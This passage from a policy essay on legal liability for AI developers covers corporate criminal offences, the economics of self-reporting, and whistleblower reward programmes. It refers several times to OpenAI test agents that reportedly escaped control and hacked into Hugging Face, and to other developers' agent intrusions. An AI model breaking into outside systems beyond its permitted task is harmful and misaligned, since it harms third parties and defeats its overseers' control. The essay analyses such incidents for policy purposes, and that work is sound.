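| *Dotterweich* and *Park* | Senior officers | The company broke food and drug law, and the officer had the authority to prevent it | An officer can claim to have been powerless, and prosecutors must then disprove it |
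| Anti-money-laundering law | Banks and other financial institutions | The institution wilfully failed to maintain an adequate programme | Inadequate precautions are the crime |
| Slabe's offence | Companies that develop and deploy AI | The AI caused harm above the threshold | The company must prove that its precautions were reasonable |

Slabe's offence goes further than any of these. Section 199 reverses the burden of proof only after prosecutors have shown that a human being committed fraud. The American rules leave the burden with the prosecution.

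The anti-money-laundering rule may be a better model for near misses, since a bank can be guilty without proof that its failure caused a particular harm. An AI version would need a clear definition of an adequate safety programme. British ministers had to publish guidance on fraud prevention, which the Home Office describes as advisory. Developers would need similar guidance to know what a court might consider reasonable.

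### What the British offences have produced

Failing to prevent bribery has been a crime in Britain since 2011. Parliament added a similar offence for tax evasion in 2017, and section 199, which covers fraud, took effect in September 2025. Travers Smith's *Crisis Management And Investigations Circular (Q3 2026)* (2026) says no prosecution under section 199 had been reported after its first year. A year is too short to judge it, because large fraud investigations often take several years.

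The tax offence has been in force longer. The tax authority brought the first prosecution in August 2025, against a company called Bennett Verby (Mayer Brown, 2025). The provisional trial date is September 2027, ten years after the offence took effect.

Bribery cases have mostly ended in deferred prosecution agreements (DPAs). Prosecutors charge the company, suspend the case while it meets agreed conditions, and drop the charges if it complies. A judge must approve the agreement. The Serious Fraud Office has made 13 DPAs since 2014, for bribery and other economic crimes (Curzon and Sallybanks, 2026, *Revised Corporate Cooperation Guidance*). Twelve came before July 2021 and brought in about £1.7 billion. There were no more until May 2026, although two large companies, Petrofac and Glencore, pleaded guilty in the meantime.

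Ultra Electronics, a defence supplier, reported suspected corruption in 2018 and entered into a deferred prosecution agreement (DPA) in May 2026. According to Trowers & Hamlins' *Early lessons from Ultra Electronics*, the company agreed to pay a £10 million penalty and £4.8 million in costs. One contract it had pursued was worth up to £200 million. The case took eight years, and by the end Ultra had new owners and leaders. A case against an AI developer might move faster if the company had already admitted what its agents did, as OpenAI has.

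Juries have rarely had to decide whether a company's precautions were good enough. The first contested trial of the bribery defence was in 2018, when a jury convicted Skansen Interiors, a small refurbishment contractor. The judge imposed no punishment because the company was dormant and had no assets.

Slabe hopes for "a trial of the safeguards, with evidence, in public". Judging by the British record, a large developer would more likely settle. A deferred prosecution agreement comes with a published statement of facts, but the company and the prosecutors agree on it in private, and no opposing lawyer questions the witnesses.

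Slabe accepts that convictions would be rare and says the aim is to change how the industry behaves. The British offences have made companies review their procedures, but it is much harder to tell whether bribery or fraud has fallen as a result. Clifford Chance's *Failure to prevent fraud* (2026) still asks companies whether they test their controls or merely document them.

### Treating the AI's conduct as the company's

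Diamantis, a law professor at the University of Iowa, proposes changing the law to treat an algorithm's conduct as a company's own if the company has substantial control over the algorithm and claims substantial benefits from it. A company has control if, for example, it can modify the algorithm and shut it down. In his view, Uber had enough control over the car that killed Herzberg. He also argues that current law encourages companies to replace employees with algorithms, because they can then avoid liability for the same misconduct.

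OpenAI would probably meet both conditions. It designed and ran the agents, and it wanted the results of the tests. It could argue that it had lost control of the agents and gained nothing from their cheating. But companies are often liable for employees who disobey instructions, and Diamantis models his rule on that liability.

A court that accepted this would find that OpenAI itself had broken into Hugging Face. Prosecutors would still need to prove a guilty mind. Diamantis would infer it from patterns of harmful conduct. OpenAI reportedly admitted more than 80 losses of control, which might be such a pattern. Slabe replies that a pattern may be hard to prove, and that METR has described such an investigation as complex and expensive.

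Slabe also objects that respondeat superior ignores how good the company's safeguards were. This is a fair criticism of the rule as courts now apply it, and of *Employed Algorithms* (Diamantis 2022), which proposes holding a company liable as if the algorithm were a human employee. It is less convincing against Diamantis's 2021 article, which requires separate proof that the company was at fault. One practical advantage of Diamantis's approach is that judges might be able to extend respondeat superior without waiting for Congress, since judges developed the rule.

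*We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI*, a post on LessWrong, goes further and proposes that anyone who deploys an AI be criminally liable for its actions as if they had done them themselves. For crimes that require intent, the court would ask whether the AI had it. If an AI hacked a system, its deployer could be guilty of hacking however careful they had been, whether that was OpenAI or someone running a downloaded model at home.

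One commenter objected that if their dog bit someone, they should pay for the stitches, but the law should not treat them as if they had intentionally bitten the victim. A second objected that the proposal would treat companies more harshly for what their AI does than for what their staff do. Prosecutors probably would not have charged OpenAI if a human employee had hacked Hugging Face, the commenter argued, because Justice Department guidelines discourage charging a company over one junior employee's misconduct. A third replied that the employee could at least be prosecuted and fired, while nothing similar happens to a model.

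Slabe would not convict a careful company. He says the Supreme Court has largely limited criminal liability without fault to regulatory offences with modest penalties. He also thinks a conviction would carry less condemnation if a company could be convicted despite doing everything right.

### Shareholders and executives

Shareholders bear the cost of a criminal fine, though most had no say in how the company tested its models. Part of a fine on OpenAI would fall on the OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns a large stake. Slabe sees the risk to shareholders as a way of reaching the people behind the company, but a civil penalty of the same size would cost them just as much. A criminal conviction adds public condemnation and sometimes further consequences. According to Clifford Chance, it can affect a company's ability to compete for public contracts, which could cost a developer with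 government customers more than the fine.

Slabe's offence would apply only to companies, but a legislature could add a rule for executives based on *Park*. A head of research with the authority to stop the tests could then be guilty without knowing about the alerts. This would give decision-makers a personal reason to find out what was happening. A small fine under such a rule seems defensible, but prison seems defensible only if the executive was at fault. The Australian workplace-manslaughter laws that Slabe helped introduce allow up to 25 years in prison for company officers, but they require proof of negligence.

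Prosecutors might also charge the wrong people. OpenAI's on-call staff, who advised on 27 June that the run didn't need to stop, would be easy to blame, like the backup driver in the Uber case, but more senior people had decided to test hacking agents with some safeguards off. A rule like the one in *Park* would help because it bases liability on who had authority.

In practice, criminal cases may lead to few convictions of individuals. BCL Solicitors complains in *Corporate Self-Reporting* (2026) that after companies agreed to deferred prosecution agreements (DPAs), the individuals accused of the wrongdoing were almost always acquitted or never prosecuted. The firm defends companies and executives, so its view of DPAs is not neutral, but the pattern it describes is a reason to doubt that corporate cases will lead to personal accountability.

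### Court supervision and model bans

Courts can impose conditions as well as fines. TD Bank's plea deal included about $1.8 billion in financial penalties, five years of probation and three years of independent monitoring. Ultra must report to the Serious Fraud Office on its compliance programme every year for three years. Section 199 provides only for a fine, but the 2023 Act also lets courts consider a serious crime prevention order, which can restrict what a convicted company does.

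A monitor at an AI developer could check that test machines were properly sealed and that someone had the authority to stop each run. Few people have the expertise to do this well, and many of them work for developers or depend on access to their models.

Slabe also wants courts to be able to withdraw a model or withhold one of its capabilities. Withdrawing the research model would have added little in July, because OpenAI itself locked it away. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part in the attack, and withdrawing it would have affected customers uninvolved in the tests.

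In the LessWrong discussion, one commenter proposed banning a convicted model and its close relatives for a set period. The developer would have to show that it had made the model safer before anyone could use it again. Another commenter worried that businesses with products built on the model could lose access because of someone else's strange prompt. It may also be impossible to build a model that nobody can trick into breaking the law, and the rule could then become a ban on AI models in general. The first commenter would therefore punish unprompted crimes, like the attack on Hugging Face, more severely than crimes a user had worked hard to cause.

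A ban would be hardest to enforce on models whose weights anyone can download. The commenter suggested requiring large server operators to scan for banned models, but conceded that people could get around this.

For a breach during testing, restricting the tests would make more sense than restricting the model. A court could bar a developer from running hacking agents with safeguards off until a monitor had approved the test environment. California is already asking a civil court to change how OpenAI conducts its tests, and the state does not have to prove its case beyond reasonable doubt. If the main aim is to make testing safer, a civil injunction is probably quicker than a prosecution.

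## Do penalties make developers hide incidents or avoid looking for them?

A heavy penalty can discourage a developer from reporting that its agents have broken into another company, and from looking for such break-ins in the first place. Concealment is easier to prove than a failure to look, because it leaves emails and payments that investigators may later find. A developer that never reviewed its logs has no known break-in to conceal, so it leaves no such evidence.

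In theory, a company's decision to report an incident depends less on the size of the penalty than on how much the company saves by reporting. Organisations in many fields clearly fail to report a lot of what goes wrong, but the evidence that fear of penalties is the main reason is much weaker.

### When does reporting pay?

*Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) gives the standard model. A company that reports pays an amount *r*, while one that stays silent pays a larger amount, *s*, only if the authorities find out, which happens with probability *p*. A company that cares only about money reports when *r* is no more than *p* × *s*.

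Suppose the penalty for a concealed break-in is $50 million and the chance of discovery is 10%. Concealing the break-in costs the developer $5 million on average, so it reports only if reporting costs less than that.

A higher penalty discourages reporting if it applies to the incident itself, but encourages reporting if it applies only to concealment. Suppose a hidden incident has a 10% chance of being discovered. If the law charges $50 million whether or not the developer comes forward, silence saves the developer $45 million on average. Raising that charge to $500 million increases the saving to $450 million. But if the law raises only the penalty for concealment to $500 million, the developer will report if doing so costs less than $50 million. The warning that heavy penalties lead developers to hide incidents is therefore correct only for penalties on the incident itself.

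Reporting an incident is worthwhile for a developer only if the the penalty discount for reporting is at least as large as the chance that the incident would otherwise go undiscovered. If the chance of discovery is 10%, the discount must be at least 90%. Kaplow and Shavell observe that real discounts are often modest even where the chance of punishment is well below 100%.

In this example, a 90% discount does not weaken deterrence, because a break-in costs the developer $5 million on average whether it reports or not. The discount also saves the authorities the cost of investigating companies that confess, and an early report can limit the damage. Hugging Face, for example, could have replaced its stolen credentials sooner if OpenAI had recognised the attack and warned it. A larger discount would weaken deterrence. If reporting cost only $1 million, the developer would no longer spend $3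 million to prevent a break-in.

The model is less encouraging once it includes publicity. Suppose news of the break-in would cost the developer another $10 million in lost customers and lawsuits, however it came out. A developer that reports the break-in is certain to lose this money, while one that stays silent loses it only if someone finds out.

| Chance of discovery | Developer reports if the penalty for reporting is at most | The same, if publicity costs another $10 million |
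|---|---|---|
| 5% | $2.5 million | Does not report even if the penalty is zero |
| 10% | $5 million | Does not report even if the penalty is zero |
| 25% | $12.5 million | $5 million |
| 50% | $25 million | $20 million |

In the first two rows, forgiving the whole penalty is not enough. The state would have to raise the penalty for concealment or get better at discovering incidents.

The maximum penalty for not reporting an incident under California's SB 53 is $1 million. If the chance of discovery is 10%, the expected penalty is at most $100,000, and defending a single lawsuit could easily cost more than that. The penalty alone therefore gives developers little reason to report, though some may still do so because they want to obey the law or worry about how concealment would look.

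Kaplow and Shavell suggest several reasons people fail to report even when the law encourages them to. Some underestimate the penalty or the chance of discovery. Some do not realise what they have done, like a firm that does not know a chemical it uses is a regulated toxin. Others know from their own circumstances that discovery is unlikely. AI developers may often be in the last group, because the records of a test are on their own machines and the victim may never notice an intruder who only looked around.

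### Why might a company prefer not to look?

The model above assumes that the company knows about the break-in. *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* (Arlen, 1994) examines what happens when the company also chooses how closely to monitor its employees. The paper is about respondeat superior, the rule that makes a company guilty of its employees' crimes. Under that rule, a company that investigates itself may deter some crimes, but it also produces evidence that can convict it of the crimes it fails to deter.

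Suppose a developer with weak monitoring has ten break-ins a year. Each has a 10% chance of discovery and carries a $50 million penalty, so the developer expects to pay $50 million. A thorough review of its logs would let it prevent four of them. But the review would also create records that employees would read, and both the records and what the employees knew would raise the chance of discovery for each of the other six to 50%. The developer would then expect to pay $150 million, three times as much, even though the review made the public safer.

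A discount for reporting might not solve this, because a discount large enough to make a developer report break-ins it has found can be too small to make it look for them. After the review, the developer would accept a penalty of up to $25 million for reporting each break-in, since that is the average cost of staying silent. But at $20 million each, six reports would cost $120 million, far more than the $50 million it expected to pay without looking. The penalty for each report would have to fall below about $8.3 million before the review was worthwhile, even if the review were free.

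The result depends on how many break-ins the review prevents. If it prevented nine of the ten, the developer would expect to pay only $25 million and would want to look.

*Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (Arlen and Kraakman, 1997) distinguishes measures that prevent misconduct from measures that expose it. Strict liability penalizes a developer for every break-in, however diligent the developer was. It encourages developers to disconnect test machines from the internet, because that reduces break-ins without making the remaining ones easier to discover. But it may discourage them from reading the agents' transcripts afterwards, because that exposes misconduct. If the penalties were heavy, a developer might build excellent sandboxes but keep very few logs.

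The American government has tried to fix this through its sentencing guidelines for organisations, which since 1991 have offered lower fines to companies that run good compliance programmes, report their own crimes and cooperate. Arlen (2012), in *The Failure of the Organizational Sentencing Guidelines*, argues that the reductions are too small to make up for the greater chance of punishment these steps bring. The percentage reductions are smallest for large companies whose managers took part in the crime, and these are also the cases prosecutors find hardest to detect alone.

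As evidence, Arlen cites research showing that crimes at publicly held companies lasted as long after the guidelines as before. If companies had started to look harder and report sooner, the crimes would probably have ended earlier. This evidence is indirect, since many other things affect how long a crime lasts. From 1999, the Justice Department went further than the guidelines by encouraging prosecutors not to charge companies that police themselves and cooperate. Arlen thinks this gives companies a much stronger incentive to do both.

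Arlen nonetheless supports criminal liability for companies. In *Countering Capture* (2022), she argues that companies can more easily use their political influence to weaken purely civil enforcement. She objects to punishing a company that has investigated and confessed as severely as one that has not.

Her argument only partly fits AI. She attributes much of the benefit of corporate self-policing to employees who behave better because they might go to prison, and nobody can prosecute an AI agent. A developer also has a commercial reason to investigate that a company whose sales team pays bribes may lack, because reviewing transcripts helps it find out how an agent escaped and prevent another escape. But the developer has the same incentive to avoid incriminating evidence. That incentive may even be stronger, because plaintiffs can use what a developer knew about one escape to argue that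 it is liable for the next, as LASST has done against OpenAI.

The law limits how far ignorance can protect a company. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the US Supreme Court held that a defendant counts as knowing a fact if it believed the fact was highly probable and deliberately avoided confirming it. An executive who told staff to stop reading the logs after an alert might fall under this rule. A company that never paid for a review probably would not, although a court could still find it negligent.

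### Does liability discourage research into a model's risks?

Ramakrishnan thinks both negligence and strict liability can discourage developers from studying the dangers of their own models. Suppose a developer's researchers test whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, and find that it can. If somebody later uses the model that way, the victims' lawyers will want the research because it could help prove that the model contributed to the harm. It would also show that the developer knew of the danger, which could expose the developer to punitive damages as well as compensation.

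A developer that did no such research would be harder to sue. Ramakrishnan compares this to litigation over toxic substances, where scholars have long argued that manufacturers can gain by not testing their chemicals. He accepts that bad publicity would discourage some testing even if nobody could sue, but thinks lawsuits make the problem worse.

He expects the problem to be especially bad in AI for two reasons. First, AI developers in the United States face much weaker oversight than makers of cars, chemicals and consumer products. Regulators in those industries can demand tests or recalls, which offsets the temptation to stay ignorant. Second, the public depends on AI developers to discover what their models can do, because the developers employ so many of the leading experts and control access to the newest systems.

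Ramakrishnan argues that developers would still have reasons to avoid creating damaging evidence under strict liability. A victim would no longer need to show that the developer was careless, but evidence of carelessness could still persuade a jury to add punitive damages or award more for pain and suffering. The victim would also still have to prove that the model caused the harm, so the developer would have a reason to avoid creating evidence of that too.

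His example is a developer deciding how to release a model that criminals could use for cyberattacks. If the developer keeps the model on its own servers, it can log what each customer does, and those logs may later be evidence that an attacker used the model. If it publishes the weights, victims will find it much harder to prove which model the attacker used. A developer that wants to avoid creating evidence therefore has a reason to choose the more dangerous kind of release. A jury might hold that choice against the developer under negligence, but under strict liability it would not consider whether the choice was reasonable.

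The example is persuasive about missing evidence, but it omits that under strict liability the developer would also have to pay for the extra harm caused by the more dangerous release. A developer would choose that release for legal reasons only if the lower chance of being held liable outweighed the greater harm. If publishing the weights doubled the expected harm but cut the chance of proving causation from 50% to 10%, the developer's expected payments would fall by 60%. If the chance fell only to 40%, they would rise by 60%.

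#### What can defenders of liability say?

Weil predicts nearly the opposite. He expects strict liability to make developers search for new safety measures, which should encourage research because a developer cannot fix a danger it has not found. His argument does not cover disclosure, and a developer could study a risk closely without telling anyone.

Both predictions can be right, but for different kinds of harm. When victims are likely to notice the harm and trace it, not knowing about the danger does not protect the developer from paying, so it benefits from finding the danger early. Hugging Face, for example, noticed the July attack without OpenAI's help. When victims are unlikely to notice the harm, or cannot tell which model caused it, the developer's own research may be the best evidence against it, so liability gives it a reason not to do that research.

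Weil's proposed charge for near misses looks vulnerable to concealment, because small incidents are the easiest to hide. If the chance of discovery is 10%, a developer facing a $1 billion charge saves $900 million on average by not reporting the incident. Becker's rule, which divides the charge by the chance of discovery, would raise the charge to $10 billion and the average saving to $9 billion.

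His insurance requirement might help, because an insurer could refuse to cover a developer that had not looked for problems. But the developer would then worry that a victim's lawyers could obtain whatever it had shown the insurer.

Research can also help a developer in court. The family of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself after ChatGPT allegedly encouraged him, is suing OpenAI. OpenAI argues that it tested the model thoroughly before release, including for its effects on users' mental health, which a company that had done no testing could not argue. Ramakrishnan acknowledges that diligence can be a defence, but thinks the records of it also give the other side material to attack.

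In the Raine case, the family alleges that OpenAI released the model over the objections of some of its safety researchers. The family could not make this allegation if those researchers had never raised concerns, so a cautious lawyer might conclude that staff should put less in writing.

But the lawsuit also brought the alleged dispute to public attention. Lawsuits can force companies to hand over documents they would never have published, and Ramakrishnan cites evidence that private lawyers' investigations have helped start car recalls. Liability may therefore lead a company to do less research but increase the share of it that outsiders eventually see. Nobody has measured either effect for AI developers.

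Ramakrishnan considers making developers pay extra damages if they fail to investigate or disclose the harm they cause. This would penalize concealment, as Kaplow and Shavell recommend based on their model. He doubts that changing liability rules can fully solve the problem, and wants the law to require developers to investigate risks under independent supervision.

### What have AI developers actually done?

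By the time OpenAI disclosed the July attack, Hugging Face had already found evidence pointing to it. The chance of discovery was high, so the disclosure is weak evidence of what OpenAI would do if it expected an incident to stay hidden.

California's use of OpenAI's own count of more than 80 losses of control may worry other developers. A rival that had never counted its incidents would have had no such number to give, so its lawyers might reasonably conclude that not counting is legally safer.

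But it is unclear whether OpenAI volunteered the figure, since Bonta's office had subpoenaed the company before suing. If OpenAI provided it in response to the subpoena, the state was using evidence it had demanded, not punishing a voluntary disclosure. The public also learned from the investigation about incidents that OpenAI had allegedly not disclosed. According to International Business Times UK, OpenAI said in October that it was continuing a broader review of its models' activity and had notified the organisations affected. The threat of penalties had apparently not stopped OpenAI from looking for incidents, though ending the review during an investigation would have been hard to defend.

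Anthropic's review of its own test runs is better evidence against the idea that liability makes developers avoid looking for incidents. The company chose to review its logs and announce the three intrusions it found, even though it could already have faced claims under hacking and negligence law and had just seen the trouble a similar incident caused OpenAI.

Still, Anthropic looked for intrusions only after the attack on Hugging Face. It may have thought that regulators would soon ask every developer about them, or that admitting to three smaller intrusions would do little damage while attention was on OpenAI. It also markets itself as a careful company, so it had more to gain from candour than some of its competitors. If Bonta's examination of Anthropic ends in a large penalty based mainly on what the company disclosed, the next developer may decide not to look for intrusions or not to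 disclose them.

The New York Times' *A Hacker Stole OpenAI Secrets, Raising Fears That China Could, Too* (Metz, 2024) reported that a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems in early 2023. The hacker took details about the company's technology from a forum where employees discussed their work, but did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. Executives told staff at a meeting in April 2023 and also informed the board. They did not tell the public or the FBI, reportedly because they reasoned that the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners, and was a private individual with no known link to a foreign government.

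The public learned of the breach from a newspaper about 15 months later. Fear of a fine may not explain OpenAI's silence, because American breach-notification laws mostly protect personal data and the company may have had no duty to report the theft of research secrets. In Kaplow and Shavell's terms, silence carried no penalty, so even mild embarrassment was enough to make reporting the worse choice. A fine for being hacked would have given OpenAI another reason to keep quiet, but a penalty for failing to report might have changed its decision.

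### How did Uber hide its breach?

Uber had a duty to report the breach it suffered in late 2016, when two hackers copied data about 57 million of its passengers and drivers, including about 600,000 driver's licence numbers, and demanded money. The FTC was already investigating Uber over an earlier breach in 2014. Joe Sullivan, Uber's chief security officer, had given the agency sworn testimony about the company's security ten days before he learned of the new breach.

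Uber paid the hackers $100,000 through its bug bounty programme, which normally rewards researchers who report security flaws. In return, the hackers signed confidentiality agreements that falsely stated they had taken no data. The breach stayed secret for about a year, until a new chief executive investigated and disclosed it.

In 2018 Uber paid $148 million to settle with the American states. Federal prosecutors later agreed not to charge the company, partly because its new managers had disclosed the breach. But they charged Sullivan, and in 2022 a jury convicted him of obstructing the FTC's investigation and concealing a felony. The judge sentenced him to three years' probation and fined him $50,000. An appeals court upheld the conviction in 2025.

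The Uber case fits the theory that expected penalties encourage concealment, because reporting a second breach during an investigation of the first would have been unusually expensive. However, the people who hid the breach may have been protecting themselves more than the company. Uber's security chief had just described the company's defences under oath, which gave him personal reasons to hide a new breach, whatever fine Uber might face. Hiding it was also a bad financial decision for Uber, unless its managers thought the breach was very likely to stay secret.

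Sullivan was convicted for the cover-up, not the breach, and Kaplow and Shavell would also put the penalty on the cover-up. His conviction gives other security chiefs a strong reason to report what they find. It might also lead some to look less hard for incidents or leave decisions to lawyers, but there is little evidence either way.

The incidents at Uber and the AI developers all became public, so they cannot show how common concealment is. A company that successfully hid a breach, or never looked for one, would not be among these cases. The cases also cannot isolate the effect of penalties, because nobody knows what the same executives would have done if the fines had been larger or smaller.

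### How much goes unreported in other fields?

*Do Firms Underreport Information on Cyber-Attacks?* (Amir, Levi and Livne, 2018) compares cyberattacks that listed American companies disclosed themselves with attacks that the companies withheld and outsiders later exposed. Share prices fell by about 3.6% in the month when outsiders exposed an attack, but by only 0.7% when the company disclosed it. The paper concludes that companies tend to withhold the more serious attacks. It estimates that managers disclose an attack when investors already think there is about a 40% chance that one has happened.

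That pattern matches the model, in which companies report once discovery looks likely. But investors may also have been punishing the concealment itself, which would make the hidden attacks look more serious than they were. The study could not include attacks that nobody exposed. It also measured stock market reactions, so it does not establish that companies stayed silent because of legal penalties.

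Researchers in medicine can get closer to the true number of incidents, because patients' records exist whether or not anyone files a report. *'Global Trigger Tool' Shows That Adverse Events in Hospitals May Be Ten Times Greater Than Previously Measured* (Classen et al., 2011) examined the records of 795 patients at three American hospitals. Trained reviewers found 354 cases of harm in the records, while the hospitals' voluntary reporting systems had picked up four.

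Fear of lawsuits explains only part of this. *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012), by the inspector general of the US health department, found that staff had not reported 86% of cases of harm to Medicare patients, most often because they had not thought of the harm as something to report. OpenAI's failure to recognise what its agents' messages meant was a similar problem, and lower penalties would not have solved it.

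A survey of doctors also casts doubt on how much liability discourages disclosure. *US and Canadian Physicians' Attitudes and Experiences Regarding Disclosing Errors to Patients* (Gallagher et al., 2006) surveyed 2,637 doctors. Canadian doctors face a much milder malpractice system, yet their attitudes to admitting errors were broadly similar to those of American doctors. The researchers suggested that medical culture might be a bigger obstacle than the threat of a lawsuit. But the survey relied on doctors' own accounts, and telling a patient about a mistake is different from reporting one to a regulator.

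Organisations may also overestimate how much disclosing their mistakes will harm them. The University of Michigan's hospitals began telling patients about medical errors and offering compensation when the hospital was at fault. *Liability Claims and Costs Before and After Implementation of a Medical Error Disclosure Program* (Kachalia et al., 2010) reports that lawsuits then fell from 2.13 to 0.75 a month for every 100,000 patient encounters. The study had no comparison group, so some of the fall may have had other causes. AI developers may not see the same result, because an attorney general may still pursue a case where a patient would have accepted an apology and a payment.

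The most direct evidence on enforcement comes from *Coerced Confessions* (Short and Toffel, 2008), which studied a US federal programme that reduces penalties for companies that disclose their own environmental violations. Facilities were more likely to disclose violations if regulators had recently inspected them or taken other enforcement action. The threat of enforcement seems to have encouraged disclosure, probably because managers thought the government might find the violations anyway. No American regulator routinely inspects the records of AI tests, so a developer that hides a break-in has less reason to expect the government to find it.

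## Do whistleblower rewards work in other industries?

Regulators may not see a developer's test records, though its employees do. Agencies that police fraud have a similar problem, because most of the evidence is inside companies, and they have long paid insiders to report it. Research broadly supports this practice. Larger rewards produce more reports, including more that the government considers worth pursuing, and there is some evidence that they deter fraud. But rewards do little if the agency offering them brings few cases, and the main American securities regulator now brings fewer than half as many as it did three years ago.

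### How a tip becomes an award

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, runs the best-known reward programme. Congress created the programme in 2010 through the Dodd-Frank Act, which reformed financial regulation. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) explains how the agency decides who gets paid.

Suppose an accountant discovers that her employer, a listed company, has invented millions of dollars of sales. She submits a tip to the SEC, which she can do anonymously if a lawyer represents her. She has to come forward before the SEC asks her about the matter, and her information must come from her own knowledge or analysis. SEC staff then decide whether to investigate. If they do, she may spend months explaining transactions to them and pointing out documents and witnesses.

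Suppose the SEC wins an order for $20 million. The accountant can claim an award because the sanctions exceed the $1 million threshold. After the SEC posts a notice of the case, she has 90 days to apply.

An SEC whistleblower award must be between 10% and 30% of the money the SEC collects. If a company pays $12 million before going bankrupt, the whistleblower will get between $1.2 million and $3.6 million. She can probably expect $3.6 million, because the SEC presumes a 30% award when it expects the maximum to be no more than $5 million and the whistleblower has done nothing wrong. One whistleblower in 2025 saved investigators a great deal of time but received no money when the SEC granted the award, because it had not yet collected any.

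For larger awards, the SEC chooses a percentage within the range. It pays more to whistleblowers who provided important information, helped extensively or used the company's own reporting system. It pays less to those who took part in the wrongdoing, interfered with that system or waited unreasonably long to report.

Most people who apply for a whistleblower award get nothing. In the fiscal year ending September 2025, the SEC gave awards to 48 people and refused 275. It often refuses because investigators never used the applicant's information.

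### Suing on the government's behalf

The False Claims Act, which dates from the Civil War, covers fraud against the federal government. Its qui tam rule lets a whistleblower sue in the government's name. For example, a nurse who finds her hospital billing the government for treatments it never gave would file a lawsuit, which the court keeps secret while the Justice Department investigates. The department then decides whether to take over the case.

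A company that loses the case owes three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each false claim. The whistleblower typically receives 15% to 30% of the recovery, according to JD Supra's *DOJ’s 2025 False Claims Act Report Cites $6.8 Billion in Recoveries*. The share is 15% to 25% if the government takes over the case and 25% to 30% if it does not. On a $10 million fraud, the nurse could receive up to $9 million from the tripled damages alone.

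The biggest difference from the SEC programme is that a qui tam whistleblower can continue the case if the government declines to take it over. An SEC whistleblower cannot do this if the agency's staff do not pursue the tip. The qui tam rule therefore protects against a passive agency, but it also lets people pursue cases that government lawyers may have judged weak.

### The Justice Department's pilot programme

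In August 2024 the Justice Department's Criminal Division started a three-year pilot programme to reward tips about corporate crimes that other reward programmes did not cover well, such as some kinds of bribery. In May 2025, under the Trump administration, the division expanded the programme to cover more crimes, including customs fraud, immigration offences and crimes involving drug cartels.

After victims have been compensated, the pilot pays whistleblowers a share of forfeited money, the proceeds of crime that the government seizes. If a company made $50 million from a contract it won through bribery, someone who exposed the bribe could get up to $15 million. But if a crime brought in no money, there would be nothing to share, however large the fine. The department also has complete discretion over whether to pay.

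| | SEC programme | False Claims Act | Justice Department pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the whistleblower does | Submits a tip | Files a lawsuit | Submits a tip |
| What it covers | Violations of securities law | Fraud against the federal government | A list of corporate crimes |
| Minimum size of case | Sanctions above $1 million | None | Forfeiture above $1 million |
| Whistleblower's share | 10–30% of the money collected | 15–30% of the recovery | Up to 30% of the first $100 million and 5% of the next $400 million |
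| If the government does not act | No award | The whistleblower can continue alone | No award |

### Enforcement and awards under the present administration

The Trump administration has kept the reward programmes going, as Cleary Gottlieb's *Whistleblowing in Focus* (2026) points out. But the SEC has brought far fewer cases. National Law Review's *2026 SEC Enforcement Results* compares the last four fiscal years:

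| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enforcement actions | 784 | 583 | 456 | 348 |
| Money ordered, adjusted | $4.9 billion | $3.6 billion | $2.7 billion | $0.86 billion |
| Tips received | 18,000 | 24,000 | 27,000 | 26,000 |
| Whistleblower awards | $600 million | $255 million | $60 million | $158 million |

The adjustments matter most for 2025, when the SEC's unadjusted total was a record $17.9 billion. For 2026, they remove $235 million that a court treated as already paid in another case.

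The number of actions was falling before Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, so the present administration is responsible for only part of the decline. But it has clearly changed the SEC's priorities. Financial Planning's *SEC finds little to celebrate in record $18B penalty haul* reports that the agency dropped more than a dozen cases related to cryptocurrency. When the SEC (2026) announced its results, its chairman, Paul Atkins, said that actions and financial remedies "are not the only or most telling measures" of enforcement.

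Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Denies All Whistleblower Awards in First Quarter of 2026* reported that the SEC had rejected all 24 award claims it decided between October and December 2025, a period that included a six-week government shutdown. By the end of that fiscal year, the SEC had made awards to 65 people, more than in either of the previous two years. Smoak (2026), in *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026*, sees strong support for the programme within the agency but also a stingier approach to awards. Smoak's law firm represents whistleblowers, so it has an interest in larger payments.

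The 2026 awards largely reflect older investigations, because awards come years after the tips that earn them. The rise that year therefore does not mean that someone who submits a tip now has better prospects. Future awards will depend partly on the $1.095 billion that the SEC ordered in 2026 before adjustments. Even if every case had come from a whistleblower and the SEC collected every dollar, awards of 30% would total about $330 million, little more than half of what it awarded in 2023.

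By contrast, False Claims Act settlements and judgments exceeded $6.8 billion in fiscal year 2025, the highest annual total in the law's history, according to the Justice Department's *False Claims Act Settlements and Judgments Exceed $6.8B in Fiscal Year 2025*. Whistleblowers also filed a record 1,297 qui tam suits. Bloomberg Law's *DOJ Received Record $6.8 Billion From False Claims Act in 2025* (2026) attributes more than $5.3 billion of the total to whistleblowers' suits. However, not all of this money has been collected, because the total includes judgments under appeal, one of them a $1.6 billion verdict against a Johnson & Johnson subsidiary, according to the Anti-Fraud Coalition's *Fiscal Year 2025 Numbers at a Glance*.

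Qui tam suits have also survived a constitutional challenge, at least for now. In 2024 a federal judge in Florida ruled that whistleblowers who sue for the government exercise the powers of federal officers, whom the Constitution requires the president, a department head or a court to appoint. An appeals court reversed that decision on 1 September 2026. But National Law Review's *Back to Status Quo* explains that the court sent two other constitutional arguments back to the judge to decide.

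### Do rewards expose more fraud?

The most influential study, *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010), identified who first exposed each of 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed about 17% of them, more than either auditors or the SEC.

The study then compared health care with other industries. Whistleblowers in health care can often claim rewards under the False Claims Act because the government pays many of the bills. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care and 14% elsewhere. Rewards are a plausible explanation for the difference, but health care differs in other ways too. Its staff may feel a stronger duty to patients, for example, and false bills leave a paper trail that many employees can see. Health care also made up only a small part of the sample, so a few cases either way would have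 changed the 41% noticeably.

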